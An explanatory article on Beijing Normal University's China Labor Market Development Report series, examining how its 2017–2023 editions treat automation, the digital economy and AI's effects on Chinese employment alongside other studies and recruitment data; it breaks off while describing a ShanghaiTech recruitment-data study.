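# The China Labor Market Development Reports on Technology and Jobs

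## Who produces the reports and which editions deal with technology

The China Labor Market Development Report (中国劳动力市场发展报告) is a series of book-length studies of jobs, pay and employment policy in China. The labor market research center of Beijing Normal University has produced it since 2011 under the economist Lai Desheng (赖德胜). Each volume covers one theme, and twelve volumes had appeared by December 2023. Several discuss technology as one of several causes of change, but the twelfth, *Labor Market Change in the Digital Economy Era*, is the only one since 2017 with a title that refers to it.

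### The center and its head

Beijing Normal University set up the center in 2003, eight years before the first report. Wang Shoujun, a vice president of the university, described the center's work at the launch of the 2018 edition, according to BNU Business School's *Launch Event of Labor Market Session of CALE* (2019). The center does academic research on labor markets, employment and human capital (the schooling and skills that workers bring to a job) and advises policymakers as a think tank.

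In the 2010s Lai was dean of the university's Business School and director of the center (BNU Business School, *The 6th "China Labor Market Development Forum"*, 2016). In December 2018 he also became the first president of the labor market branch of the China Association of Labor Economics (the "CALE" of the launch notice). By 2020 he had moved to the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials. BNU Business School's *The 10th China Labor Market Development Forum* (2020) lists him as deputy director of its department of social and ecological civilization. He still gave that department as his affiliation in *增强人才培养的劳动力市场适应性* (Lai, 2024), an article on fitting university training to the labor market.

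Lai continued to lead the reports while at the Party School, so they are policy research from inside the system they advise. According to BNU Business School's *The Seminar on Labor Market Reform in the Era of Digital Economy* (2023), he introduced the 2023 volume as a response to the Party's call to strengthen and expand the digital economy, and as a scientific basis for carrying out the government's employment strategy. The reports may well identify problems in the labor market, but they are unlikely to conclude that the strategy itself is wrong.

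### From theme to launch forum

The 2018 edition, *2018中国劳动力市场发展报告* (2018), lists Lai, Li Chang'an, Meng Dahu and Wang Qi as its authors. Li and Meng were deputy directors of the center, though Li was a professor elsewhere in Beijing, at the University of International Business and Economics. Su Lifeng, of the same university, presented the 2020 edition, and Gao Chunlei, from a trade union academy in Beijing, presented the 2021 edition. Su and Gao may not have written the editions they presented, but the names suggest that "the center" is more a network of economists around Lai than a single university department.

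Beijing Normal University Press published the 2021 and 2023 volumes. Around each launch, in late November or December, the center and the Business School hold a forum where Lai usually speaks and a colleague summarizes the contents. The school then posts an English notice of the event. These notices are a main source on the series for anyone without the book, but they are not independent. The center supplied the text of the 2020, 2021 and 2023 notices, and Sun Zhijun, the Business School's Party secretary, both presented the 2023 volume's findings and reviewed the notice about them. Praise in the notices, such as the description of the series as a "brand" in Chinese labor research, therefore comes from the people who produce it.

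The summaries of the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 editions each list eight "characteristics" of the labor market, and the 2021 summary lists eight trends. Policy advice follows, usually under five headings. The evidence is unlikely to have divided naturally into eight parts every time, so the number is probably a way of organizing a long book for its readers. Each item may rest on a measurement, a description of known facts or a forecast.

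### The editions since 2017

The themes and dates below come from BNU Business School's notices. *The 7th China Labor Market Development Forum* (2018) covers the 2017 edition, and *Seminar on China Labor Market Development Report 2019 Press Conference* (2019) covers the 2019 edition. For the 2021 edition, *Notification of Conference* (2021) is the invitation and *The 11th China Labor Market Development Forum* (2021) describes the event.

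| Edition | Place in the series | Theme | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7th | The labor market as China tries to become a strong manufacturing nation | December 23, 2017 |
| 2018 | 8th | Balance in the labor market during "high-quality development" | December 16, 2018 |
| 2019 | 9th | Adjustment to China's opening to the world economy | December 15, 2019 |
| 2020 | 10th | Regional patterns of work and migration | December 12, 2020 |
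| 2021 | 11th | Trends in the "new development stage", the official name for the period that began with the 2021–2025 plan | December 19, 2021 |
| 2023 | 12th | The digital economy | December 22, 2023 |

The 2016 edition dealt with women's employment. Speakers at the 2020 launch recalled other editions on the quality of employment, the wage gap, disabled workers and working time, but did not give their years.

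The series is billed as annual, but it skipped 2022. The center counted the December 2021 edition as its 11th report and the December 2023 book as its 12th. Guests at the 2023 seminar congratulated the center on publishing "for 12 consecutive times", although the reports did not appear in 12 consecutive years.

The 2023 volume is also easy to miss because the school's notice does not list it as a "China Labor Market Development Report" with a year attached, unlike the earlier ones. The notice gives its title as both "Labor Market Change" and "Labor Market Reform", and the Chinese word, 变革, can mean either. The book is about how digital technology changes the labor market and what the government should do in response.

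A few searches in Chinese and English up to early December 2026 found no 13th study, on AI or any other subject, and nothing later than the 2023 volume. They could have missed a book with little publicity, but the school's website carried a notice for every edition from 2016 on, and there was no sign of a new one in December 2024 or December 2025. A launch in the last weeks of 2026 would fit the usual schedule.

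### How far the reports name AI

Neither the titles since 2016 nor the volumes' English summaries use the term "artificial intelligence". In the 2018 abstract, Lai and colleagues wrote of "emerging technology" that threatens to replace some industries. At that edition's launch, Lai called technological progress the most important influence on changes in the labor market. In the school's account of the event, only a guest, Yin Jiankun of the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, mentioned AI, describing its "dramatic impact". The 2019 notice does not mention technology. The closest reference to AI in the 2020 summary is advice to use internet platforms to make work less dependent on location, and in the 2021 summary it is the digital economy. By 2023 the terms used are "intelligent automation" and "digital skills".

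A few months before the 2023 volume came out, Lai (2023) named ChatGPT, AI and big data in a sentence about the future of work in the essay *增进劳动力市场发展的平衡性*. He expected their spread to push more people into informal employment, which often comes without a formal contract and with weaker insurance. He linked this to job polarization, in which jobs grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale while the middle shrinks. Since Lai was already aware of AI, "digital economy" looks like a choice of frame, and it is also the Party's own term for the subject. A summary of a few hundred words can leave out a whole chapter, so a volume may still discuss AI at length. The 2017 and 2018 editions came out years before ChatGPT, so they cannot be read as evidence on generative AI.

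### Jobs lost, jobs added and jobs unfilled

The vocabulary changes, but the question remains whether a technology removes more jobs than it adds, and whether the people who lose work can take the new jobs. Economists call the loss of jobs the substitution effect and the gain the creation effect. A technology substitutes for workers when it does their tasks. It creates jobs when somebody has to build and maintain it, when it makes a product cheaper so that customers buy more, or when it opens a new market. *デジタル時代の雇用変革* (Bao 2023), a set of slides by the Chinese labor researcher Bao Chunlei, lists both effects alongside polarization and better matching of workers to jobs. Its examples of new occupations include the AI trainer, who prepares and labels the material from which a system learns.

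In an invented example, a furniture workshop employs 40 people, and the owner buys automatic saws that do the work of 15 of them. The substitution effect is 15 jobs. Tables become cheaper and orders rise, so the owner needs 4 technicians to program the saws and 8 more people for assembly and delivery. The creation effect is 12 jobs, so the two effects together leave the workshop with 3 fewer jobs than before.

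More than 3 people could end up out of work, however. Suppose that 7 of the 15 displaced workers move into assembly and delivery, and that none of the other 8 can program a saw or will take the last delivery job at the wage offered. The town then has 8 unemployed workers and 5 vacancies. This is structural mismatch, in which jobs stay unfilled while people are unemployed because skills, places or expectations do not fit. Training can help with part of the problem, but even if the unemployed filled all 5 vacancies, the remaining 3 people would need new jobs to be created.

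The 2018 edition describes a mismatch in skills, with a shortage of highly skilled labor alongside unemployment among the low-skilled. Lai's 2023 essay gives more weight to expectations. Some parts of the Chinese labor market offer stable, well-paid work with prospects, and young people base their hopes and the lowest wage they will accept on those jobs. Because there are few of them, graduates queue for them while employers elsewhere cannot recruit. Lai counted this among the causes of an urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 that passed 20 percent for a time in 2023. The distinction matters for claims about technology's effect on jobs, because graduates who are holding out for secure office jobs have not been displaced by automation.

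Recent figures show both versions. Caixin's *China’s Labor Market Faces Severe Structural Mismatch, Report Finds* (2026) covers a study in which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the recruitment platform Zhaopin divided the number of résumés submitted from January to October 2025 by the number of openings. Caixin's AI-generated digest gives a national average of 59 résumés per opening, with 248 in engineering management and 8 in delivery work. The ratio somewhat overstates the contrast because an office applicant can send dozens of résumés in an evening, while a courier may sign up through an app without writing one. Wang Xiaoping (2026) writes in *以高质量职业技能培训破解结构性就业矛盾*, an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, that skilled posts in key fields have had more than two openings per job seeker year after year.

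Universities are slow to correct such gaps. Wang Zhanren (2026), in *就业评价如何嵌入高校分类改革*, pointed out that a new degree program often takes three or four years from application to its first graduates, while industries change every month or quarter. A job that is short of workers when the program opens may be automated by the time the students finish. Wang therefore wanted universities to follow trends over three to five years and ignore single-year swings.

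### Employment-first policy

The government's general response is its employment-first policy, which Lai's essay defines as making employment the main goal of macroeconomic policy and aligning other policies with it. Premier Li Keqiang's work report of March 2019 gave it the status of a macro policy for the first time, as China Daily noted. In September 2024 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued joint guidelines on the strategy, which make graduates' employment an important basis for deciding a university's resources and enrollment. A plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in June 2026.

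Training is a large part of the current version. The government intends to subsidize more than 50 million training places over the five years, according to People's Daily's *推动高质量充分就业取得新进展* (2026). The newspaper's example is Yongzhou, a city in Hunan province that trains people for occupations that are short of workers, such as AI trainer and drone pilot. The city filled 11,000 places in the first half of 2026, and more than 5,000 trainees found work, though nobody reported how many would have found it without the training.

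The 2021 edition and the 2023 volume both recommend employment-first policy, and the 2023 volume lists it first. By then it had been national policy for more than two years, so the recommendation endorses existing policy. Any new advice has to be in the details, such as which skills to teach and how to protect platform workers.

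## Machines and skill shortages in the 2017 and 2018 editions

In the 2017 edition, the center examined what happens to the labor market when China tries to become a strong manufacturing nation. The question arose from Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for industry that the State Council had issued in May 2015. Ernst (2016), in *From Catching Up to Forging Ahead in Advanced Manufacturing*, described the plan as an answer to an emerging labor shortage. Factories would use more robots and networked production so that each worker produced more.

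Manufacturers faced a shrinking supply of workers while manufacturing employment was falling. Liu (2017), in a report for the State Council's Development Research Center, noted that the working-age labor force was shrinking in absolute terms and concluded that industry would need better-qualified people. Manufacturing lost more than two million jobs a year from 2014 to 2017, as Zhuo and Huang (2019) reported in *Manufacturing Industry Could Create a Major Channel for Employment Opportunities*. Machines may account for part of that loss, but the job count also falls when factory workers leave for service jobs such as meal delivery, and Zhuo and Huang found that labor-intensive services had taken the leading role in employment.

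Little is known about how the center dealt with this. Li Chang'an presented eight characteristics of the labor market at the launch, but BNU Business School's notice does not list them and mentions only new opportunities, challenges and problems. Several searches in Chinese and English found no abstract of the book, list of the characteristics or description of the book's data. Some news media covered the launch, so a fuller account may exist. For now, the 2017 edition cannot be used as evidence of how robots affected Chinese jobs.

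For the independent study *中国劳动力市场技能缺口研究* (2016), more than 30 researchers led from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, with support from the bank JPMorgan, combined official statistics, labor market data and large surveys. They found a widening gap between the demand for highly skilled workers and the supply, which raised the pay for skills. The hardest people to find were managers with an international background and specialists in strategic planning. Automation is not an obvious cause of either shortage.

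### How the Labor Market Balance Index works

Much more is available on the 2018 edition, including the book's abstract and articles that its authors and their colleagues wrote for a newspaper in March 2019. The articles include Gao and Meng (2019) on the findings and a companion piece by Wang Qi and Li Biao on the theory.

Wang and Li defined a balanced labor market by four conditions. The supply of labor matches demand, pay responds quickly to shortages and surpluses, workers can move freely, and the government can correct the market's failures. The Labor Market Balance Index turns these conditions into a number in three steps:

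1. The researchers take nine indicators (the "third tier") from data of the labor ministry and the National Bureau of Statistics.
2. They combine the nine into four scores (the "second tier") for supply and demand, pay, mobility, and government management.
3. They combine the four scores into one index, in which a higher number means a better-balanced market.

The abstract and the articles do not list the nine indicators or give their weights, but they do include some details. Caixin's *China's Labor Market Has Grown More Balanced, Report Says* (2019) describes the pay score as covering income and income inequality. According to Gao and Meng, the score for government management is based on social insurance, such as pensions and unemployment cover, so it measures something much narrower than how well the government manages the labor market.

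| Score | 2007 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | not given | not given | not given |
| Pay | 51.9 | 61.7 | +9.8 |
| Mobility | 43.0 | 69.5 | +26.5 |
| Government management | 43.1 | 71.0 | +27.9 |
| Whole index | 53.6 | 64.7 | +11.1 |

The missing row matters most for technology and skills because it concerns how well jobs and workers match. A composite index can rise while one of its parts gets worse. For example, an invented town might score 70 for supply and demand and 40 for each of the other three parts, which gives an index of 47.5 with equal weights. Ten years later, more residents have insurance and migrants move more freely, so those two scores rise to 65, and the score for pay rises to 50. But employers now want skills that local people lack, so the score for supply and demand falls to 50. The index has risen by 10 points to 57.5, although workers and jobs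 match less well than before.

The same may have happened in the real index. If the four scores had equal weights, the published figures would imply that supply and demand fell from 76.4 to 56.6. This is an illustration, not the center's finding, since the true weights may differ. But even if the weights are unequal, as long as the index is a weighted average with fixed weights, the supply and demand score must have fallen if mobility and government management together had more than about 42 percent of the weight.

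Gao and Meng did not report such a fall. They wrote that government action made this score swing widely and that it had risen year by year after 2015, though the series ends in 2016. Lai and colleagues linked the swings partly to "over control during crisis". The rise from 53.6 to 64.7 is therefore good evidence that insurance and mobility improved, as the center measured them, but weak evidence that workers were better matched to vacancies.

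The accounts of labor mobility also appear to conflict. In their abstract, Lai and colleagues wrote that mobility was gradually decreasing and that household registration, which ties access to many public services to a person's official home, was still an obvious barrier. Yet the mobility score rose by more than 26 points, which Gao and Meng partly credited to registration reform. Both accounts could be right if mobility rose for most of the decade and then slipped, or if the score measures something other than how many people move. Checking the list of indicators would settle which explanation is correct.

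### Trends and regional gaps

Two of the eight characteristics concern changes over time. The first is that the index rose overall, and the third is that after a shock it returned to its earlier level within one or two years and then kept rising. Caixin mentions one shock, the global financial crisis, which caused a slight drop in 2008. Gao and Meng attributed the recovery to job searches, movement between industries and regions, and government support. These causes can't be separated using a single episode. The episode is also a poor guide to what happens when a technology permanently removes an occupation, because exporters can rehire when foreign orders return, but a factory that has bought a welding robot may never need its welders back.

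The regional results are more informative. Gao and Meng covered 11 provinces, municipalities and autonomous regions, and found high scores in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang. Central and western areas scored lower, though most were improving. Caixin adds Beijing to the high scorers and names Qinghai, Sichuan, Yunnan and Guizhou among the low ones. In Henan, in central China, the score fell while the province was going through an industrial transformation. This is the closest the index comes to showing industrial change straining a labor market, but it is only one province, and the change need not have involved new machines.

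A second index, from *劳动力市场高质量发展的测度及时空特征*, gives a less favorable picture of the regions from 2010 to 2019. It uses an entropy method, which gives more weight to indicators that vary more between places and years. This method can still produce odd weights, but other researchers can check them. Labor market quality rose everywhere except in the Northeast, and the gaps between regions widened, mainly because the East differed from the rest. None of the ten places that Caixin and Gao and Meng name is in the Northeast, so the center's sample may have largely missed this old industrial region.

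### Scarce skills and rusting golden bowls

Lai and colleagues discussed technology under the fourth characteristic, which they called the coexistence of "High Skill Thirsty" and "Golden Bowl Rusting". A golden rice bowl is a Chinese expression for a secure and well-paid job. In some industries employers struggled to fill highly skilled posts, while in others emerging technology threatened to replace the business itself, so workers faced unemployment and the loss of pay that had come from a monopoly.

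Gao and Meng wrote that job polarization had already appeared in Chinese cities, with demand rising first for high-skilled workers and later for low-skilled workers. They gave banking, where incomes had fallen, as an example of a rusting bowl. They expected technological change to disturb the balance of the labor market in the short term but improve it in the long term.

The wording leaves some doubt about which shortage the authors meant. The Chinese phrase for the first half of the finding, 一岗难求, usually describes a job that applicants can hardly get, but the English abstract refers to vacancies that employers can hardly fill. Training helps mainly with the second problem. The abstract is clearer and fits the authors' other remarks about skills, so it is probably the better guide.

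The banking example is also weaker evidence for the effect of technology than it appears. Gao and Meng first attributed the fall in bank incomes to a change in the structure of industry, then described the whole pattern as an inevitable result of technological development. But a bank can lose monopoly profits to a new competitor even if no machine does a clerk's work. To separate the effects of competition and automation, a researcher would need to know which tasks disappeared in which branches, and whether banks that bought more technology cut more staff. The summaries don't include such figures.

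At the launch, Meng said that technological progress leads to an imbalance between supply and demand, and Lai ranked it as the most important influence on changes in the labor market. BNU Business School records no evidence from either speaker for these claims. They are the judgments of experienced labor economists and may be right, but the index did not test them, because none of its four headings measures technology.

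### Five policy choices

Li Chang'an set out the edition's five recommendations in another of the newspaper articles. The government should create more and better jobs. It should narrow the gaps between urban and rural areas and between regions, partly by building new centers of employment outside the few large cities where workers concentrate. It should end sex discrimination in hiring and share the cost that employers attach to childbirth, which had grown since the state began to allow two children per family. It should raise workers' skills to keep up with technology. And it should reduce inequality through higher pay for low earners, more direct taxation and wider social insurance.

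Only the fourth recommendation is about technology. In Li's version, universities should adjust their mix of degree subjects to the labor market, and workers should have access to lifelong learning and acquire a general ability to adapt as well as technical skills. Li accepted that technological progress would inevitably hurt traditional industries in the short term and put some people out of work for a time, so he also asked for better unemployment insurance and an early-warning system for job losses. He named AI and robotics only as fields that urgently needed skilled staff, and attributed job losses to technological progress in general.

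The recommendations are sensible but do not follow closely from the index. Its four headings do not include skills or sex discrimination, although an unlisted indicator could cover either. A government could raise its score without retraining anyone, by enrolling more people in social insurance.

Lai was more cautious in his 2023 essay than he had been five years earlier. He described a race between human capital and technology. If skills accumulate more slowly than technology advances, he wrote, the labor market becomes less balanced and income gaps widen. He added that development policy narrows the gaps between regions, while technological progress and industrial upgrading can widen them. He said research was still needed to determine which effect is stronger.

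### What it would take to show that technology was the cause

Researchers cannot answer that question with an index of national trends, because too much else changed between 2007 and 2016. The population aged, universities produced more graduates, migrants gained easier access to cities and the world economy went through a crisis. Ageing alone could cause much of the structural mismatch that appears to come from technology. Cai Fang (2025), in *中国人口老龄化与结构性就业矛盾转换*, found that the fit between workers and jobs is poor at young ages, improves in mid-career and then declines. The age distribution of China's workforce has roughly the opposite shape, with many people at the ages where the fit is worst.

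Economists usually estimate the effect of robots on employment by comparing cities. They measure each city's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries in an early year with the number of robots each industry later installed nationwide, so a city full of car plants has higher exposure than one full of garment workshops. They then compare how employment changed in cities with high and low exposure, after allowing for other differences such as exposure to foreign trade. But firms often buy robots because workers have become scarce or expensive, so a city can lose workers before it gains robots. To address this, researchers commonly use the number of robots that the same industries installed in other countries, since a labor shortage in one Chinese city cannot have caused those purchases.

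A report that Yu and Li (2018) wrote for the China Development Research Foundation shows that the trap is real in China. It came out in August 2018, four months before the center launched its own edition. The foundation's researchers visited manufacturers in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu and found that some had cut their workforce by 30 to 40 percent in three years. The firms automated largely because wages were rising fast and workers were scarce, and local governments encouraged them.

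Caixin's *AI May Worsen Structural Unemployment in China* describes a company in Jiangsu that makes products for Apple. Its automatic equipment cost 130,000 yuan (about $19,000), as much as employing two workers to do the same job for a year. The equipment could therefore pay for itself in a year, not counting maintenance and power. Meanwhile, firms in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, were finding it extremely hard to recruit technicians for automated equipment. These examples fit the center's description of routine work disappearing while skilled posts go unfilled.

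The survey measures automation more directly than the index does, but it does not provide a national estimate. "Some" firms may mean only a handful, and a researcher interested in automation is likely to visit firms that automate heavily. The 30 to 40 percent figure also does not cover what happened to the workers afterwards. If they found jobs in a growing service sector, the effect on total employment could be small. Yu and Li expected services to absorb much of the shock because the sector was expanding while the labor supply was starting to shrink.

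For other industries the foundation relied on outside forecasts, several of them from companies with a stake in the subject. Sequoia Capital China, an investor in AI firms, funded the project. The research arm of the online retailer Alibaba reported that AI in e-commerce created more jobs than it replaced. Boston Consulting Group expected China's financial industry to employ 9.93 million people in 2027, with AI disrupting about 23 percent of the jobs and eliminating about 390,000. McKinsey estimated that 40 to 45 million full-time workers across the whole economy would be displaced between 2016 and 2030. These projections all depend on assumptions about how fast firms adopt the technology, and they predate today's language models.

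The foundation's advice went further than the center's. Both wanted lifelong training and stronger social insurance. Yu and Li also proposed starting with preschool education in poor villages, revising employment statistics to capture irregular work, and trying out a basic income in some poor rural areas, exhausted mining towns and places hit hard by industrial change. They considered a tax on robots but thought its legal basis and practical design needed more work. These proposals were better suited to the risk of lasting displacement than the center's, since training alone adds no jobs.

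China has far more robots now than when either report appeared. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which uses figures from the International Federation of Robotics. Electronics makers installed 96,400 of them and car makers 78,900. These figures don't measure how many workers the robots replaced. The federation, an industry body, expects labor shortages to keep driving demand, so some of the robots will fill jobs for which factories could not find workers.

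Cui (2025), in *中国式现代化进程中的劳动技能结构变迁*, used a statistical model to separate the effects of workers' age, their generation and the calendar year. Cui found that Chinese jobs have come to require more complex problem-solving and more social skill, and less skill in technical operation. Cui saw both new opportunities and a risk that technology would replace workers whose skills had stopped developing. The result supports the 2018 edition's emphasis on adaptability and is a reason not to train people narrowly to run one kind of machine. But the three effects are hard to separate, because a person's age and year of birth together determine the calendar year. A trend in skill requirements can also come from the growth of services.

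Economists have since shifted their attention from whole jobs to the tasks within them. ShanghaiTech's *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场* (2026), for example, describes AI as rearranging tasks more than abolishing jobs. Besides the substitution and creation effects, the task approach covers technology that helps workers with tasks they keep. In a review for Peking University, Yi and Zhou (2026) concluded that the approach still could not fully explain the changes in China's jobs, skill requirements and incomes. They want models that include how firms, workers and families respond to one another. For example, a family that expects machines to take over routine work may keep a child in school longer, which affects which skills are scarce a few years later.

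## The digital economy and new forms of work from the 2020 edition on

The 2020 edition, on regional patterns of work, presented technology as a way to overcome distance. The center divided the years since 1978 into four stages of labor mobility. In the latest stage, from 2012, migration slowed and jobs gathered around several hubs. One of the edition's five recommendations was to use internet platforms to "break the boundary of labor space", in BNU Business School's translation. A platform can show a job seeker in Gansu a vacancy in Hangzhou, or let that person do the job from Gansu. The school's summary mentions better exchange of information, which fits the first use more than the second, but gives no estimate of either effect. Much platform work, such as meal delivery, still has to be done locally.

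A year later, the center forecast that new forms of employment would become "the new normal". "New forms of employment" is the official term for work that people find through digital platforms, often without a standard labor contract. BNU Business School lists better protection of these workers' rights among the 2021 edition's nine policy options. The government was already working on such protection, and in 2021 eight ministries issued a guideline that set out platforms' responsibilities toward people who do not fully meet the definition of an employee. Beijing, Shanghai and five other places also began piloting injury insurance between 2021 and 2023, according to a Peking University report on digital employment.

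The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The same report cites a national survey that counted 84 million workers in new forms of employment, or 21 percent of all employees. Xinhua reported that Jinan University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin found a rise from 13.8 percent in early 2020 to 19.1 percent in early 2023. Growth may have slowed since then. *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？* (Guo Jinhui, 2026) reports that Yang Zhiming, a former vice minister of labor, put the number of people in delivery, ride-hailing and similar services at 85 million in 2025. But these counts probably use different definitions, so the comparison is loose.

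### Four channels in the 2023 volume

At the launch of the 2023 volume, Sun Zhijun said that digital technology affects the labor market through larger markets, intelligent automation, platforms and digital skills. BNU Business School's notice gives no examples, but other sources do.

Sellers create jobs when they can reach customers who used to be too far away. *Flexible work tipped to expand in digital economy* (Cheng, 2023) reports that Zigui, a tangerine-growing county in Hubei province, took up e-commerce and developed new kinds of jobs. One worker there moves the harvest by drone. If online orders rise, the county will also need more packers and drivers. However, people who buy fruit from Zigui may buy less from growers elsewhere, so the national gain in jobs may be smaller than the county's.

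Intelligent automation takes over tasks, and its effect on a job depends on the tasks that remain. ShanghaiTech compares telephone customer service with Java programming. Language models can do a large share of both jobs. Scripted conversations and service tickets make up nearly all of the customer service job, so little remains for a person to do. A programmer still has to design the system, fix it when it fails in use and make it work with other systems.

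Platforms connect customers with workers, most of whom they do not employ directly. *“数实融合”下的平台经济与包容性就业* (Li Jianqi and Huang Weichen, 2024) compares platform jobs with similar jobs elsewhere, using online job ads from 2014 to 2022. The ads for platform jobs offered higher pay and required less schooling and experience, especially for outdoor work such as delivering meals or driving. But part of the extra pay makes up for missing social insurance and uncomfortable conditions, so a courier who earns more than a warehouse worker is not necessarily better off. A courier's income also depends on how many orders come in, so it may differ from the advertised pay.

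Digital skills matter because new tools change what employers want. A warehouse that moves its records online, for example, may look for a clerk who can use inventory software. Zhang Yi, Situ Dongbo and Li Xiumin (2025), in *企业数字化转型、城市数字基础设施与劳动力数字技能需求*, found that firms that had gone further in adopting digital technology asked for more digital skills in their job ads. They used a language model to build a vocabulary of digital skills from the official list of occupations, searched the ads for these terms and matched the results with the annual reports of listed companies.

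### The eight characteristics and the evidence for them

Sun then presented eight characteristics of the labor market in the digital era. The notice gives no data set, sample or estimate for any of them. The book may contain measurements, but for now all eight count as the center's arguments. The table shows what would test each one.

| The center's claim | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|
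| The digital economy changes the structure of the labor market | Moves between industries and occupations |
| It expands the boundaries of employment and work | Work outside fixed hours and workplaces, given an agreed definition |
| Digital skills are a growing barrier to employment | Requirements in job ads, and who fails to get hired |
| It improves the allocation of labor | The fit between pay and output, or between workers and jobs |
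| It can make jobs better or worse | Pay, hours, insurance and stability |
| It changes the distribution of income | Labor's share of income, and pay gaps |
| New forms of employment challenge traditional labor relations | Contracts, disputes and insurance coverage |
| It changes how the government manages the labor market | New rules and their effects |

The evidence for structural change is fairly good. Huang Qiyu, Wang Naihe and Yang Guang (2023), in *数字经济发展的就业效应*, used a national survey that follows the same families over time. They found that as the digital economy grew, people became less likely to farm and more likely to work in manufacturing or services, and that industry tended to take on highly skilled workers. The claim about boundaries depends more on definitions. Someone who sells clothes by livestream two evenings a week has no regular workplace, and a statistician has to decide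 whether this work counts as a job.

Zhang Yi and colleagues' results partly support the claim about digital skills. Longer lists of requirements suggest a higher barrier, but they do not show how many applicants failed to get a job because of them. Li and Huang's results suggest a lower barrier for couriers and drivers, since platforms let people start with little schooling. The barrier may have risen in offices and factories but fallen in delivery and transport.

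On the allocation of labor, Li Yan and Xiao Yuting (2023), in *数字经济发展对劳动力价格扭曲的影响*, used city data to compare workers' pay with an estimate of what they add to output. They found that digital development narrowed the gap, especially inland and in cities of up to five million people, and attributed this to less fragmented markets and stronger bargaining power for workers. This supports the center's claim, but pay can move closer to what workers add to output even if many of them work in jobs that do not suit their training.

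Researchers disagree more about job quality. In *数字经济发展、就业结构优化与就业质量提升*, Qi Yudong, Liu Cuihua and Ding Shulei built a provincial index of job quality for 2008 to 2018 and found that the growth of digital industries raised job quality. Qi later became dean of BNU Business School, so the study is not entirely independent evidence. A provincial average can also rise while conditions for platform workers get worse.

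Two studies of informal employment reached opposite results. Lü Kangyin, Chen Si and Jia Liwen (2023), in *数字经济如何影响就业选择?*, found that the digital economy made informal work more likely between 2012 and 2018. Chen Lin, Yu Linhui and Gao Yanli (2025), in *数字经济时代个体非正规就业选择研究*, found that it made such work less likely. The studies used different surveys, which may explain some of the conflict, but workers' motives may explain more. Chen Lin and colleagues found the decline mainly among people who had not chosen informal work, while Lü and colleagues found the increase among people who valued autonomy or support at work. Digital technology could help some people leave informal jobs and attract others to them.

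In *数字时代的就业风险分配*, Zhang Shun and Lü Fengguang (2024) give the most useful account of the effect on job quality, which the center called a "double-edged sword". They found that digital technology turns the risk of unemployment into a risk of unstable income. A worker who loses a factory job can start delivering meals within days, but so can many others, and more couriers then compete for the same orders. Much of this problem would not show up in an unemployment rate.

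Findings on income distribution also depend on which workers are studied. Zhao Chunming and three colleagues (2023), two of the four from Beijing Normal University, studied listed companies in *企业数字化转型与劳动收入份额*. They found that digital transformation raised labor's share of income, mainly through higher average wages, and did not significantly widen pay gaps inside the companies. Listed companies are mostly large, and their payrolls leave out couriers who work through contractors. Zhang and Lü, who studied a broader group of workers, found that income risk became more unequal as digital technology spread.

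The digital economy challenges labor relations. *數字化與中國用工關係的演變趨勢* (2025), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, traces standard employment back to industrial production. Factories brought stable cooperation, workers under an employer's direction, and organized labor. Labor protection grew out of these conditions. Ride-hailing drivers do not fit them well because they choose when to work, like self-employed people, but the platform's algorithm assigns their trips.

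Guangdong province let platforms pay for injury insurance without the other insurance that comes with a standard job, according to Tan Yawen (2022), a reporter for Huanqiu. But participation was voluntary for the platforms, so couriers were covered only if their company chose to take part.

### What the center recommended

The center recommended an employment-first policy with support measures suited to the digital economy, and it wanted the government to remove barriers to employment so that the digital economy could create more jobs. It also recommended improving training in digital skills, regulating platform work and distributing labor income fairly, and strengthening the foundations of the digital economy and making better use of human capital.

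These recommendations follow from the eight characteristics more closely than the 2018 edition's advice followed from its index. But the notice does not specify which barriers should be removed, which skills workers need or what platforms should be required to do. In Tan's article, the economist Li Lixing listed measures that could supply the missing detail on platforms, including minimum wages, rest rules, injury protection and changes to piece rates and commissions. These would cost companies money, and a general call for "fair distribution" does not show how much of that cost the center would accept.

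### Job-market data from the age of language models

Two large studies of online recruitment cover the years since the 2023 volume. They help in judging whether its advice still fits, but they are not a fair test of what the center knew in 2023, because both deal with language models, which the volume may hardly cover.

In *人工智能大语言模型技术影响下的劳动力市场求职错配情况报告* (2025), Zhang Dandan of Peking University and colleagues there and at Zhaopin studied more than 1.62 million pairs of jobs and applicants from January 2021 to July 2025. They counted a positive reply to an applicant as a vertical mismatch if the applicant had more schooling than the job required, and as a horizontal mismatch if the applicant's field of study did not fit the job. They measured horizontal mismatch only for people with at least a junior college education.

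Vertical mismatch rose from 52.0 to 64.9 percent of positive replies, and horizontal mismatch from 40.7 to 49.3 percent. The rise came mainly from employers' choices, because applicants' behavior hardly changed. About 40 to 45 percent of applications went to jobs below the applicant's level of schooling throughout the period. The increase in mismatch is hard to reconcile with the claim that the digital economy improves the allocation of labor, at least for these years, but it could also come from a growing number of graduates in a weak job market.

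The researchers then compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, scoring each on its exposure, meaning how much of its work language models could affect. Vertical mismatch rose less in highly exposed occupations, while horizontal mismatch showed no clear difference. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, a job received 11.3 more applications on average, and employers gave a smaller share of positive replies. *How is AI reshaping the employment market?* (Zhang and Li, 2025), the researchers' English account, attributes the better fit to clearer job ads, higher requirements and redesigned tasks.

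The higher requirements weaken this result. If a firm that used to ask for a junior college diploma for a data job now asks for a bachelor's degree, a graduate with a bachelor's degree goes from overqualified to well matched, even if the work and the pay are the same. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect higher stated requirements rather than better jobs. The data also come from a single platform, and a positive reply does not always lead to a hire.

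For a much larger study, ShanghaiTech researchers collected 743 million recruitment records from 2022 to April 2026 and removed duplicates, leaving 116 million distinct job descriptions. They used language models to extract duties and requirements from a sample of 2.31 million descriptions, grouped them into 65,200 standard items, and searched all 116 million descriptions for those items. GPT-5.5 scored each item for exposure to language models and for how much it depends on human judgment, presence or responsibility.

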